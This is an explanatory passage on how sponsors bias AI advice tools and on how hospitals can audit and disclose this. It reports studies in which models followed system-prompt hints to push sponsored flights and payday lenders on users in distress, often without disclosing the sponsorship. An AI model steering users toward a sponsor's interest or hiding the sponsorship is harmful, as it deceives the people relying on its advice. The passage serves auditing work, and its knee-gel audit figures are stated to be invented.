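If a model already picks a brand 97.5% of the time, an ad for that brand can raise its share by at most 2.5 points. A tester who used that ad would find almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model resists advertising. An ad for a product the model rarely picks would be a much more informative test.

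### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

A company that runs a chatbot can also put the sponsor's interest in the system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this with an imaginary flight-booking site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at roughly half the price.

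Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, with GPT-5.1 at 50% and Gemini 3 Pro at 37%.

The instruction left the decision to the model, and the customer asked for advice without knowing that the instruction existed. Although a model that follows its operator's instructions is arguably doing its job, it makes no difference to the customer whether the model is obedient or biased.

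On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers whose job or circumstances suggested wealth and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for the richer customers by 17.5 points and had no clear effect for the poorer ones. If medical systems behave similarly, a tester who invents only poor patients could miss much of the bias toward sponsored options.

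The size of the commission mattered far less. Maier and colleagues, a different team from the one that reanalysed the nudging studies, varied both the commission and the customer's wealth in tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by 5 percentage points or less, in no consistent direction. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that share by 78 to 80 points. The model apparently followed the general hint to favour sponsors whenever the customer could afford the fare, so a small commission could have as much effect as a large one.

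In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the customer and on whether it reasoned first. The researchers found no false statements about either flight from any model, so checking the answers for factual errors would have found nothing wrong. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the customer's choice, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship either.

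The most worrying result involved payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The models had a system prompt with instructions to promote these lenders when necessary for the user's benefit, and a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. Nine of the ten models suggested the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so 1% of the time or less.

This contrasts with the drug-ad experiment, in which the models did not clearly recommend unsuitable products. An instruction to promote something may influence a model more than an ad describing it. The drug cases also listed better options to choose from, whereas the user in debt asked an open question. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the results, but a good result with ads should not reassure a buyer about hidden instructions.

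An operator cannot assume that telling a model to favour the customer will fix the problem. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to consider only the customer's interests, both got worse, often recommending the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Most other models shifted towards the customer's interests, though many did not put them first completely. Larger models favoured the customer more in the Claude, Gemini and GPT families but less in the other four, so newer models may not do better.

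### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment on ten models whose weights anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models. Without any special request, these recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% and 53.0% of the time. The researchers then added a request of at most about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the customer's message.

| Customer's added request | Sponsored choices, ten open models | Sponsored choices, two OpenAI models |
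|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The exact rates depend on how one classifies the answers. Maier and colleagues had three models judge the same 1,000 replies from the open models, and the rate without a request was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on the judge. With the request for a table, it stayed below 2% for all three judges, so the improvement is much more certain than the starting rate.

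It is less clear whether the table caused the improvement, because the request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. Nobody tested a table without the instruction. The instruction in effect replaced a vague request for advice with a precise rule, which left the model little room to favour a sponsor.

Doctors can rarely do the same. The cheapest flight with a suitable schedule is usually a good choice, but the cheapest suitable drug may be less effective or have worse side effects, and deciding which drugs are suitable is difficult. A table of drugs might also repeat claims from an ad. The method should work best for products with the same active ingredient, where price is often the main difference. Even there, the models' choices changed only somewhat when Sato and colleagues told them to prioritise cheaper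 or generic products. One likely reason is that the flight model was given the prices, while the drug models had to recall which products were available and what they cost.

A table also cannot restore an option that someone has deleted. In the flight experiment, the cheaper flight was always on the list. If a sponsor had paid to remove it, the model would have produced a neutral table without it and picked the cheapest remaining flight.

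The request also works only if the user suspects a problem and knows what to ask. Maier and colleagues hope that schools will teach this, and that comparison sites will limit how much sponsors can overcharge. They accept that neither would protect someone in financial distress who follows the first suggestion. In their version of the payday-loan test, the two OpenAI models mentioned payday loans or lenders in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. They counted any mention, even a warning, but found few warnings in a check of 30 replies.

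### Whether free tools are worth the advertising

The strongest argument for ad-funded tools is that some doctors would otherwise have nothing as good. A small clinic may not be able to afford a subscription, and its doctors might turn to an ordinary search engine, which also carries ads. A good literature tool can help them find treatments that are missing from their order sets.

The example of the four treatments shows how this could outweigh some bias. Suppose unaided doctors achieve an average value of 8 for their patients, and the tool without ads achieves 10 by always recommending the generic pill. If ads make it recommend the branded pill to one patient in five, the average falls to 9.8. Patients do much better with the biased tool than with no tool, and slightly worse than with the same tool without ads.

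That calculation leaves out the price of the drugs. The clinic saves the cost of a subscription, but if the branded pill costs $50 more and a doctor treats 1,000 such patients a year, the ads add $10,000 to what patients and insurers pay. A drug maker will keep buying ads only if it expects the extra sales to be worth more than the ads cost. The health system pays nothing extra if those sales come from a rival drug at the same price, but if they come from a cheap generic, it can easily pay more than a subscription would have cost.

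Wu and colleagues similarly argue that anyone defending ads in chatbots in general as a way to make AI more accessible should take into account how much less useful the ads make it. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Advertising and large language models*, are particularly concerned about patients, who increasingly rely on these systems and trust their medical advice. A patient is also less likely than a doctor to know which other drugs could be used instead.

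A clinic without a budget could therefore reasonably use a free tool that keeps ads out of the model's input, especially for looking up evidence. The case for using a free tool is much weaker at a large hospital that can afford a subscription, and the case for using any tool is much weaker if sponsors can influence its instructions or list of options.

Paying for a subscription does not guarantee neutral advice. If an insurer or a hospital buys the tool, the vendor has a reason to please a customer that wants lower spending. A subscription tool built on a general-purpose model may also favor familiar brands, a bias that Sato and colleagues found even without ads.

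## Auditing an option menu step by step

Running the same cases with and without an ad tests for the ad's influence. An auditor also needs to find out what is missing from the menu, how its layout affects the advice, and what doctors do with that advice. A hospital, a regulator or an outside researcher could follow the procedure below, although few could complete every step alone.

1. Write a list of reasonable options before seeing the system's.
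2. Compare the two lists, and record each omission with the reason for it.
3. Run paired tests that change one feature at a time.
4. Examine real use, including overrides and orders from outside the menu.
5. Compare each shift in the advice with who gains from it.
6. Repeat the audit after every update.

### Writing the list and recording omissions

The auditor writes the independent list first because seeing the system's menu makes it harder to think of other options. The auditor should also date the list and stop editing it before testing starts, because they may be tempted to drop an awkward option once the results are in.

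In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 language models for advice on 19 mental health cases. Before testing, they fixed four lists with 343 options in all, covering drugs, talking therapies, procedures such as brain stimulation, and apps. Each list included an entry for no treatment, which is worth including in other menus because a model limited to the listed options cannot otherwise recommend waiting. For a person under ordinary stress, the models ranked no treatment first or joint first in 93% of their ratings.

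Even with careful lists, only 40.2% of the treatments and resources that the models named matched a listed option. The rest included drug classes, support organisations and laboratory checks. Flathers and colleagues will consider the unlisted treatments for the next version of the lists.

Whether an option seems to be missing also depends on how the question is worded. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug with US approval for binge-eating disorder. The models suggested it in 92% of answers when a doctor asked what they would recommend, but in only 18% when a patient asked. The figure rose to 79% when the patient asked specifically about medication. An auditor should therefore ask both open and specific questions.

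For each omission, the auditor should ask the menu setter for a written reason before running any paired tests, so that the setter cannot fit the reason to the results. Good reasons include a safety problem or a treatment that nobody can supply. The lack of an order code may be why an option was left out, but it is not a good reason to omit it.

Omissions deserve this much attention because they can do more harm than bad recommendations. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases adapted from real requests for specialist advice. Doctors, most of them specialists, had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

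### Changing one feature at a time

Each paired test needs a control, because almost any edit can change a language model's answer a little.

| Change | What a shift suggests | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missing option | The omission was affecting the advice | Add an unsuitable option instead |
| Reverse the list | Position affects the advice | Run the original order again |
| Remove a default | Users were accepting whatever the software ticked | Restore the default |
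| Remove a sponsor's text | The text was affecting the advice | Replace it with neutral text about the same product |

A hospital can measure a default's effect by switching it off for a random half of its doctors, or by switching it on and off for everyone, as Hershey Medical Center did with its platelet counts. Running the software twice will not show the effect, because defaults influence people's choices.

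Changing only one feature is hard. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) used 22 pairs of questions in which either a patient or a doctor described the same problem. In one pair, a patient was about to run out of alprazolam, a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus gave the doctor a schedule for reducing the dose in all five answers, but never gave the patient one. However, the questions in every pair also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, so the difference in answers can't be attributed to the doctor's title alone. Flathers and colleagues had a similar problem, because their doctors named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, while their patients named it in only seven.

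*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which researchers added a single phrase to an emergency case, such as one about the patient's housing or insurance, and compared the results for the two versions. If a language model writes the edited cases, a doctor should check them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers had models edit cases and rejected edits that were implausible or changed too much.

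Some shifts are also appropriate. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) includes a control case of lupus, a disease that often affects the skin. Removing the skin findings made the model much less likely to diagnose lupus.

### How many cases and how many runs

Suppose a system recommends a drug in a share p₁ of answers without an ad and p₂ with one. The number of independent runs needed for each version is about

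$$n = \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of this size (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no shift. For the rise from 35% to 47.6% in the drug-ad study, the formula gives 236 runs per version. Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of runs, so a rise from 35% to 38% needs about 4,000 per version, which few outsiders could manage.

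The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same case are not. If a model picks the advertised drug for a patient once, it will probably do so again, so extra runs of that case add little information about other patients.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if two runs of the same case are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if they always agree. In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues found values between 0.5 and 0.85, even though they varied irrelevant details of each case between runs. If an auditor runs each case m times and uses different cases for the two versions, the number of cases needed for each version is

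$$k = n\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With ρ = 0.5, extra runs can at best halve the number of cases, from 236 to 118.

Using the same cases for both versions is much more efficient, because differences between patients then cancel out. What remains is the variation in the shift itself, since an ad might transform the advice for one patient and do nothing for another. The number of cases becomes

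$$k = \frac{7.85\,(s^2 + w/m)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the shift across cases, and w is the random variation between runs of the same case, summed over the two versions. The table uses ρ = 0.5, which makes w about 0.24, and assumes s is 25 percentage points.

| Runs of each case, per version | Cases per version, different cases | Cases, same cases in both versions |
|---|---|---|
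| 1 | 236 | 149 |
| 3 | 158 | 71 |
| 10 | 130 | 43 |
| 100 | 120 | 33 |

Going from 10 runs per case to 100 saves only ten cases in either design. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually write more cases and run each one a few times. A pilot of about 20 cases would give rough values for s and w.

Setting the model to give its most likely answer every time, as in the triage audit, removes random variation between runs. It does not reduce variation between patients, and the results may not match those of a product that runs with different settings.

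The auditor should also choose the main comparisons in advance, because 20 comparisons on a neutral system will produce about one false alarm on average at the 5% significance level.

### Examining real use

Paired tests show only what the software recommends, so to find out what patients receive, an auditor also needs records of orders, including those doctors placed outside the software. If doctors at one clinic regularly write letters to get a treatment that is missing from the menu, and doctors at other clinics never do, the omission is probably affecting patients at the other clinics.

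Override rates need careful reading. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review, cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, so a rate of 60% is not unusual. An override can also be the right decision, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists duplicate messages and known exceptions among the possible reasons.

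An override rate is more informative when broken down by specialty and by patients' drug history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the alerts overall, 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. They also overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had already had such a drug, but only about 4% of the others. Rheumatologists may therefore override more alerts because they see more patients who already take these drugs, not because they ignore good advice, though the published totals cannot confirm this.

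Some overrides point to a faulty trigger. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant to help nurses arrange suicide assessments. It responded to diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission, and gave the nurse no way to act on it.

The strongest evidence on real use comes from comparing people's decisions before and after they see the advice. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors who examined and treated the same patients then judged the original and revised plans without knowing which were which. The health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. An auditor could use this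 design to see whether such changes favour a sponsor.

### Comparing shifts with who gains

The auditor next records who gains from each shift, using contracts, price lists and documents like those that exposed the Practice Fusion alert. One shift that benefits the menu setter proves little, but a pattern is harder to attribute to chance. If each shift were equally likely to help or hurt the setter, the chance that at least nine out of ten would help is about 1%. This calculation assumes that the ten shifts have separate causes, so five shifts that all result from one missing drug count as one.

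If someone gains from an omission, the auditor has a reason to investigate further, but a harmful omission should be fixed even if nobody gains from it. The auditor should also check costs in this step. Wu and colleagues told their raters to ignore costs, so their audit would not detect a system that replaced a generic drug with an equally good brand-name drug at five times the price. Flathers and colleagues cite a study in which the care language models recommended cost about three times as much as the care doctors gave.

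### Repeating the audit

Updates include new source documents, instructions and sponsorship deals as well as new models, and customers may not hear about them. Only five of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues tested came in a dated version that they could specify, and developers could change some of the others without notice. Flathers and colleagues also cite a study by Roy Perlis showing that someone could silently shift a model's advice on depression without changing its prompt or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A vendor's assurance that the model and prompt are the same is therefore not a good enough reason to skip a retest.

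A hospital cannot run a full audit every week, but it can keep a small set of cases for quick checks. Running about 59 cases once before and once after an update would usually detect a jump from 35% to 60%. It would miss most smaller shifts, so full audits are still necessary.

Auditors should keep the exact prompts, code and answers as well as a summary. When Maier and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on sponsored flights, they found three silent errors that someone following the original paper's description could make. Saved answers are also useful after a developer retires a model, because nobody can run it again.

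### Who can do which step

| Access | Steps it allows | Examples | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test account or direct connection to the model | 1, most of 2 and 3, and 6 | Flathers and colleagues; Gringras; Wu and colleagues | Real use, payments, and often the operator's instructions |
| Customer's logs and settings | 1 to 4, and 6 | The audit of painkiller alerts; the Nigerian clinics | The vendor's deals, and how other customers' versions differ |
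| Power to demand contracts and emails | 5, and the true reasons in 2 | The Practice Fusion investigation | Effects on patients, unless someone also collects the logs |

An outsider can compare a system's recommendations with public information about its owner's income, but cannot see private payments. A hospital can require access to logs and advance notice of updates as a condition of purchase. A regulator that receives a complaint can save time by asking outsiders to run the paired tests first, then demanding the documents behind the largest shifts.

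The vendor could carry out all six steps more cheaply than anyone else, and should do so before selling the system. Someone independent still has to write the list and choose the cases, because a vendor could easily pass an audit it designed itself.

### A small audit with invented figures

Every figure in this example is invented. A hospital uses an AI assistant that recommends treatments for painful knee arthritis. The maker of a branded anti-inflammatory gel pays the assistant's vendor and supplies a product document for the assistant's library.

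Two outside specialists list 11 reasonable options. The assistant's answers include eight of them but omit a generic version of the gel, a supervised exercise programme and a pain-relieving cream. The auditors accept the vendor's explanation that the cream is out of stock nationally, but they do not accept that the generic gel is missing because the database holds one gel per ingredient, or that the exercise programme is missing because the hospital has no order code for it.

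They then run 60 cases ten times each, in the original version and in four edited ones, and count how often the branded gel comes first.

| Change | Branded gel first, before and after | Shift, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the generic gel | 42%, 15% | −27 (−34 to −20) |
| Add the exercise programme | 42%, 33% | −9 (−15 to −3) |
| Reverse the product list | 42%, 40% | −2 (−6 to 2) |
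| Remove the maker's document | 42%, 30% | −12 (−19 to −5) |

When the auditors split the cases, they find that the whole shift in the last row, which looks like a sponsor buying influence, comes from the 15 patients with poor kidney function. Among them, removing the document cuts the gel's share from 78% to 30%, and the assistant recommends anti-inflammatory tablets instead. Among the other 45 patients, the gel's share is 30% with or without the document.

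Anti-inflammatory tablets can damage weak kidneys, but a gel delivers much less of the drug to them. Three specialists who do not know which version produced which answer prefer the gel in 14 of the 15 cases. When the auditors replace the maker's document with a neutral paragraph containing the same kidney warning, the gel's share returns to 76%. The shift therefore has a good clinical reason, although the maker profits from it. The fault is that the library had no other document with that warning.

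Next, the hospital looks at real use. Doctors follow the recommendation for the branded gel 75% of the time. At one of the hospital's eight clinics, doctors refer 20% of patients to the exercise programme by letter, compared with 2% at the other seven. The order screen pre-selects a repeat prescription for the gel. When the hospital turns this off for a random half of its 40 doctors, they order repeats for 38% of patients, compared with 61% for the other half.

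| Finding | Who gains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generic gel missing | The brand's maker, which pays the vendor | Unjustified; add it |
| Exercise programme missing | The brand's maker, though less than from the missing generic | Unjustified; create an order code |
| Cream missing | Possibly the brand's maker; not tested | Justified until stock returns |
| Repeat prescription pre-selected | The brand's maker | Unjustified unless the vendor can show that patients need it |
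| Maker's document increases gel use | The brand's maker | Good advice; use a neutral source for the warning |

The two gels have the same active ingredient and strength, so leaving out the generic wastes money but doesn't harm anyone's health. If the hospital treats 4,000 such patients a year, the omission changes the first recommendation for about 1,080 of them. At the 75% acceptance rate, about 810 receive the brand unnecessarily. If the brand costs $30 more per patient, the hospital spends an extra $24,300 a year. By the formula for the loss from the menu, leaving out the exercise programme could easily do more harm, because some patients would have done better with it than with any gel.

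The audit does not show whether the vendor left out the generic gel to please the maker or because of a badly designed database. The hospital can correct the menu without knowing the reason, but a regulator considering a penalty would need the emails.

### Where audits go wrong

A multiple-choice exam measures how accurately a model chooses from a menu, because the right answer is always on the list. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes an audit that used 500 exam questions alongside other tests, including real questions from clinicians. Three general-purpose models beat the specialist tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI on every test. Wu and colleagues penalised omissions in their scoring and found that specialist tools did better than general-purpose models. The two audits differed in several other ways, so the scoring may not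 explain the disagreement, but neither ranking is enough for a buyer to rely on alone.

A scoring guide can also miss the omissions it is meant to count. Gringras had two models score the same answers. Where one found a harmful omission, the other scored the harm as zero 86.6% of the time. Two doctors who used the second model's scoring guide agreed with that model about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras concludes that the guide was at fault because it limited the penalty for any refusal that referred the patient to usable help. Agreement between scorers shows that they applied a guide consistently, but they may all have missed the same omissions.

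Auditors from the setter's own circle are likely to share its blind spots, even if they are honest. A hospital committee that wrote an order set will tend to think its omissions reasonable. Similarly, Wu and colleagues asked eight language models to suggest the actions that doctors would later rate, so the scoring could have missed a treatment that none of the models suggested. Three authors also reported consulting work with Google or Google DeepMind, whose models the study tested. The study involved many outside specialists and used several scoring models, which makes a serious bias less likely. In *IatroBench*, a single doctor wrote every case and reference answer, and Claude Opus scored its own answers as well as its competitors'.

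The version auditors test may also differ from the one people use. Flathers and colleagues connected directly to the models, without the instructions, memory and web search that a consumer product may add. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both by hand and through a direct connection, and the products scored lower by hand in every available comparison. The tests took place in different months, so an update could explain some of the gap. A hospital can check for such differences by removing patients' details from real questions in its logs and running those questions through the test account several times. If the new answers differ from the ones doctors received more than they differ from each other, the test results may not apply to the hospital.

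People also use advice in ways that a software test cannot predict. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people were given medical scenarios and randomly assigned a language model or another source of help. According to Gringras, the models alone identified the conditions 94.9% of the time, but the people using them did no better than the comparison group.

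Finally, a fair average can hide harm to a subgroup. Raban and colleagues reviewed a randomised trial in which doctors were shown the price of laboratory tests. Testing fell among intensive care patients and rose among everyone else. Overall, the prices appeared to have no effect, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have missed both changes.

SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of AI models sorted emergency patients by urgency. The researchers made copies of 120 real cases that differed only in the patient's stated race. In 57 of 60 repeated runs, the teams treated the Black version as more urgent, and the other three showed no difference. Earlier treatment may help that patient, but it makes someone else wait. The researchers argue that such a team can pass checks on its members' accuracy and on group averages and still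 treat two otherwise identical patients differently.

To test a subgroup, an audit needs enough cases from that subgroup to detect the shift among them. The invented audit needed only 15 patients with poor kidney function because the shift among them was 48 points. It would have needed about 43 such patients, with ten runs each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 47.6%.

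## Deciding what to disclose, and to whom

Different people need different parts of an audit's findings. A hospital deciding whether to renew a contract should know that a gel's maker pays the vendor. A doctor seeing a patient benefits more from knowing that the gel has a generic version.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A menu setter can disclose who funded the tool, who wrote and edited the options, which options it left out and why, and whether a sponsor influenced a particular answer.

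| Disclosure | Patient | Clinician | Purchaser | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who funded the tool | Can ask for a second opinion | Can check another source | Can negotiate or buy elsewhere | Can look for illegal payments |
| Who wrote and edited the options | Little use | Little use during a visit | Can ask to see the drafts | Can trace who asked for a change |
| What the setter left out, and why | Can ask about the missing treatment | Can order it | Can have it added | Can compare omissions across vendors |
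| Whether a sponsor influenced this answer | Can ask for alternatives | Can compare the alternatives | Can have the sponsor's text removed | Can check the claim against the logs |

The funder's name is the easiest of these to publish, but it gives a doctor little to act on. In the worked example, a doctor who learns that the branded pill's maker funds the tool does not know whether the branded pill is the wrong choice, or what to prescribe instead. Disclosing that the list omits the generic pill is more useful, because the doctor can then order it and the patient loses nothing from the omission.

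A funder's name also does not show whether the advice is bad. The American Medical Association's *Pharmaceutical Advertising in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2021) describes alerts that Practice Fusion ran with the drug maker Merck to tell doctors when a patient might be due for a vaccine. In a test with more than 20,000 health care providers, the alerts raised recorded vaccinations by 73%. Merck sells vaccines, but many of the vaccinated patients probably benefited. A funding label would have looked much the same on these alerts as on the opioid alert in the same software.

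Influence on a single answer is the hardest thing to disclose. The model is a poor source, since only 29.9% of sampled answers in the drug-ad experiment mentioned the ad. The operator is a better one because it knows what text the model read and can measure that text's effect with paired tests. In that experiment, if the ad never moved an answer away from the advertised drug, about one in four of the answers that named the drug did so because of the ad (12.6 percentage points out of 47.6). An operator could print that figure beside the answer, but it could not tell a particular patient whether the ad had caused their answer to name the drug.

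### What the law would reveal

None of the main disclosure rules in the United States or the European Union requires a vendor to tell its users that a sponsor edited an option list.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Names the sponsor? | Shows the sponsor's edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification rule HTI-1 | In force until 28 December | Yes, if the sponsor paid for the technical work | No |
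| US certification rule HTI-5 | Final; ends HTI-1's disclosure duties on 28 December | No | No |
| Open Payments | In force | Not for payments to a software company | No |
| EU AI Act, chatbots | In force since 2 August 2026 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No | Perhaps, to a regulator that asks for the technical file |

### The US label and its removal

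The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021. In January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which required certified products to carry a kind of label for decision-support tools from 2025. Its entries are called source attributes.

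ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets out two disclosure lists. A tool based on published evidence, such as an alert built from a guideline, needed 13 entries. Four covered the research or guideline behind it, the developer, the "funding source of the technical implementation", and the dates of release and revision. The other nine covered the tool's use of patient details such as race, sex and date of birth. A predictive tool, which learns patterns from data, needed 31 entries, including its intended patients, known risks, training data, test results and monitoring plans. Mondaq's *ONC final rule on health data technology and interoperability* concluded that language models would probably count as predictive tools if a certified developer supplied them to support decisions.

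The Practice Fusion pain alert predates HTI-1, but it makes a good test of the rule. An accurate label would have named Practice Fusion as the developer and Purdue as the funder. Doctors would have seen the sponsor's name in 2016, four years before the Justice Department confirmed it. But they would not have learned that Purdue's marketers had extended-release opioids added to the list, or that the alert dropped the safety precautions in the article it drew on.

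The funding entry also had a gap, because it covered only funding for the "technical implementation". A drug maker that buys advertising, or pays for a place on the list after the software is built, has arguably not funded that, so a vendor could truthfully write that it paid for the programming itself.

The label also reached few readers, because the software had to show it only to "a limited set of identified users" at each customer. Patients and journalists had no right to see it. According to ONC, the duty extended to another company's tool if the certified developer supplied that tool as part of its own product. It probably wouldn't cover a tool that a hospital adds by itself, as hospitals can now do with OpenEvidence.

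In December 2025 the same office, then using the name ASTP/ONC, proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would abolish both lists. ASTP/ONC (2025) gave several reasons. Record-software companies had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the labels. The office knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. The duties also fell on certified developers but not on other technology companies selling similar tools.

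Plausibly, few people read the labels. A year earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!", and apparently not many did. But the lack of public evidence is a weak argument, because the labels had existed for less than a year and hospitals have no reason to publish records of who opened them. The complaint about uneven treatment is stronger, but it could equally support extending the duty to everyone, which the office replied it has no legal power to do.

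ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that the rule dropped much of the wider proposal. The rule still removes source attributes, as proposed. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the deleted paragraphs, which contain the funding entries for both kinds of tool. Developers also no longer have to show that they manage the risks of their predictive tools.

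The change takes effect on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule. Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the labels, and some argued that the real readers were hospitals' purchasing, safety and governance teams. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 entries into their contracts and ask for them again after every update. A hospital should also save its existing labels before 28 December, because a vendor may take them down from that date.

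A contract that copies the old list will have the same gaps. HTI-1 required certified software to let hospitals add their own entries, so a hospital could have added one for omitted treatments and another for edits that a sponsor requested. Both entries are worth adding to any new contract.

### Open Payments

Makers of drugs, devices and medical supplies must report what they give to doctors, teaching hospitals and, since 2021, some other clinicians such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These reports appear in Open Payments, the US database used earlier to check guideline authors. Companies don't have to report payments to software companies, so the database would not have shown the $959,700 that Purdue paid Practice Fusion.

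It would show a drug maker's payment that a software company passed on to a doctor at the drug maker's request. A software company may also have to report its own payments to doctors if it sells a regulated medical device that Medicare can pay for. Neither case covers a sponsor paying to change a menu.

A hospital can still use the database to look up the doctors on the committee that approved its order sets and see whether any took money from the maker of a pre-selected drug. The committee's pharmacists will not appear, because companies do not have to report payments to pharmacists, even though they often have as much say as anyone over which drugs a hospital lists.

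### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Act also requires AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark, with a short grace period for systems already on sale. A chatbot could meet both requirements and still recommend a sponsor's drug to every patient.

The Act sets more requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include much of the medical software that an outside body must assess before sale. Their makers will have to give buyers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks, and keep a technical file that explains the main design choices and what the system is meant to optimise. A regulator who read that file might learn why a treatment is missing from the action space. But the Act does not require the maker to record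 who paid for the choice, and the buyer does not get the file.

These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. For uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, the new date is 2 December 2027. The dates have already moved once, so a buyer should check them before relying on them in a contract.

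An older EU consumer law addresses the problem more directly. Since 2022 it has required companies to tell consumers when someone has paid for a higher place in search results. It protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover a doctor choosing a drug from a list at work, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's written answer counts as a search result.

### The coin-jar experiment

Even a complete disclosure may not help the person who reads it. The best-known evidence is an experiment in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in which students guessed the value of coins in several jars. They saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each got advice from another student who had examined the jars up close.

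The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones. Some guessers knew that their adviser wanted a high guess, and others did not.

| Adviser's pay | Average advice | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

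Guessers who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice by an extra $2.67. But their advisers had raised the estimates they gave by $4.00, so the guesses ended up $1.33 higher than when the conflict was secret. Advisers earned more under disclosure, and guessers earned less.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the worse advice. Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guesser to discount what they said. Others may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the guesser had been warned. The guessers discounted too little partly because a number is hard to ignore once you have heard it, even when you know it is unreliable.

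The experiment involved students, small sums and strangers who had no reputation to protect, and the advisers could not decline the conflict of interest. A doctor's situation differs in all these respects, so the result shows that disclosure can backfire, but not that it usually does.

### When disclosure helps

In later experiments, reported in *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, and so gave less biased advice. This is probably the best argument for making menu setters disclose their funding, since a vendor can refuse a sponsor. The argument is weaker for a company whose whole income comes from advertising.

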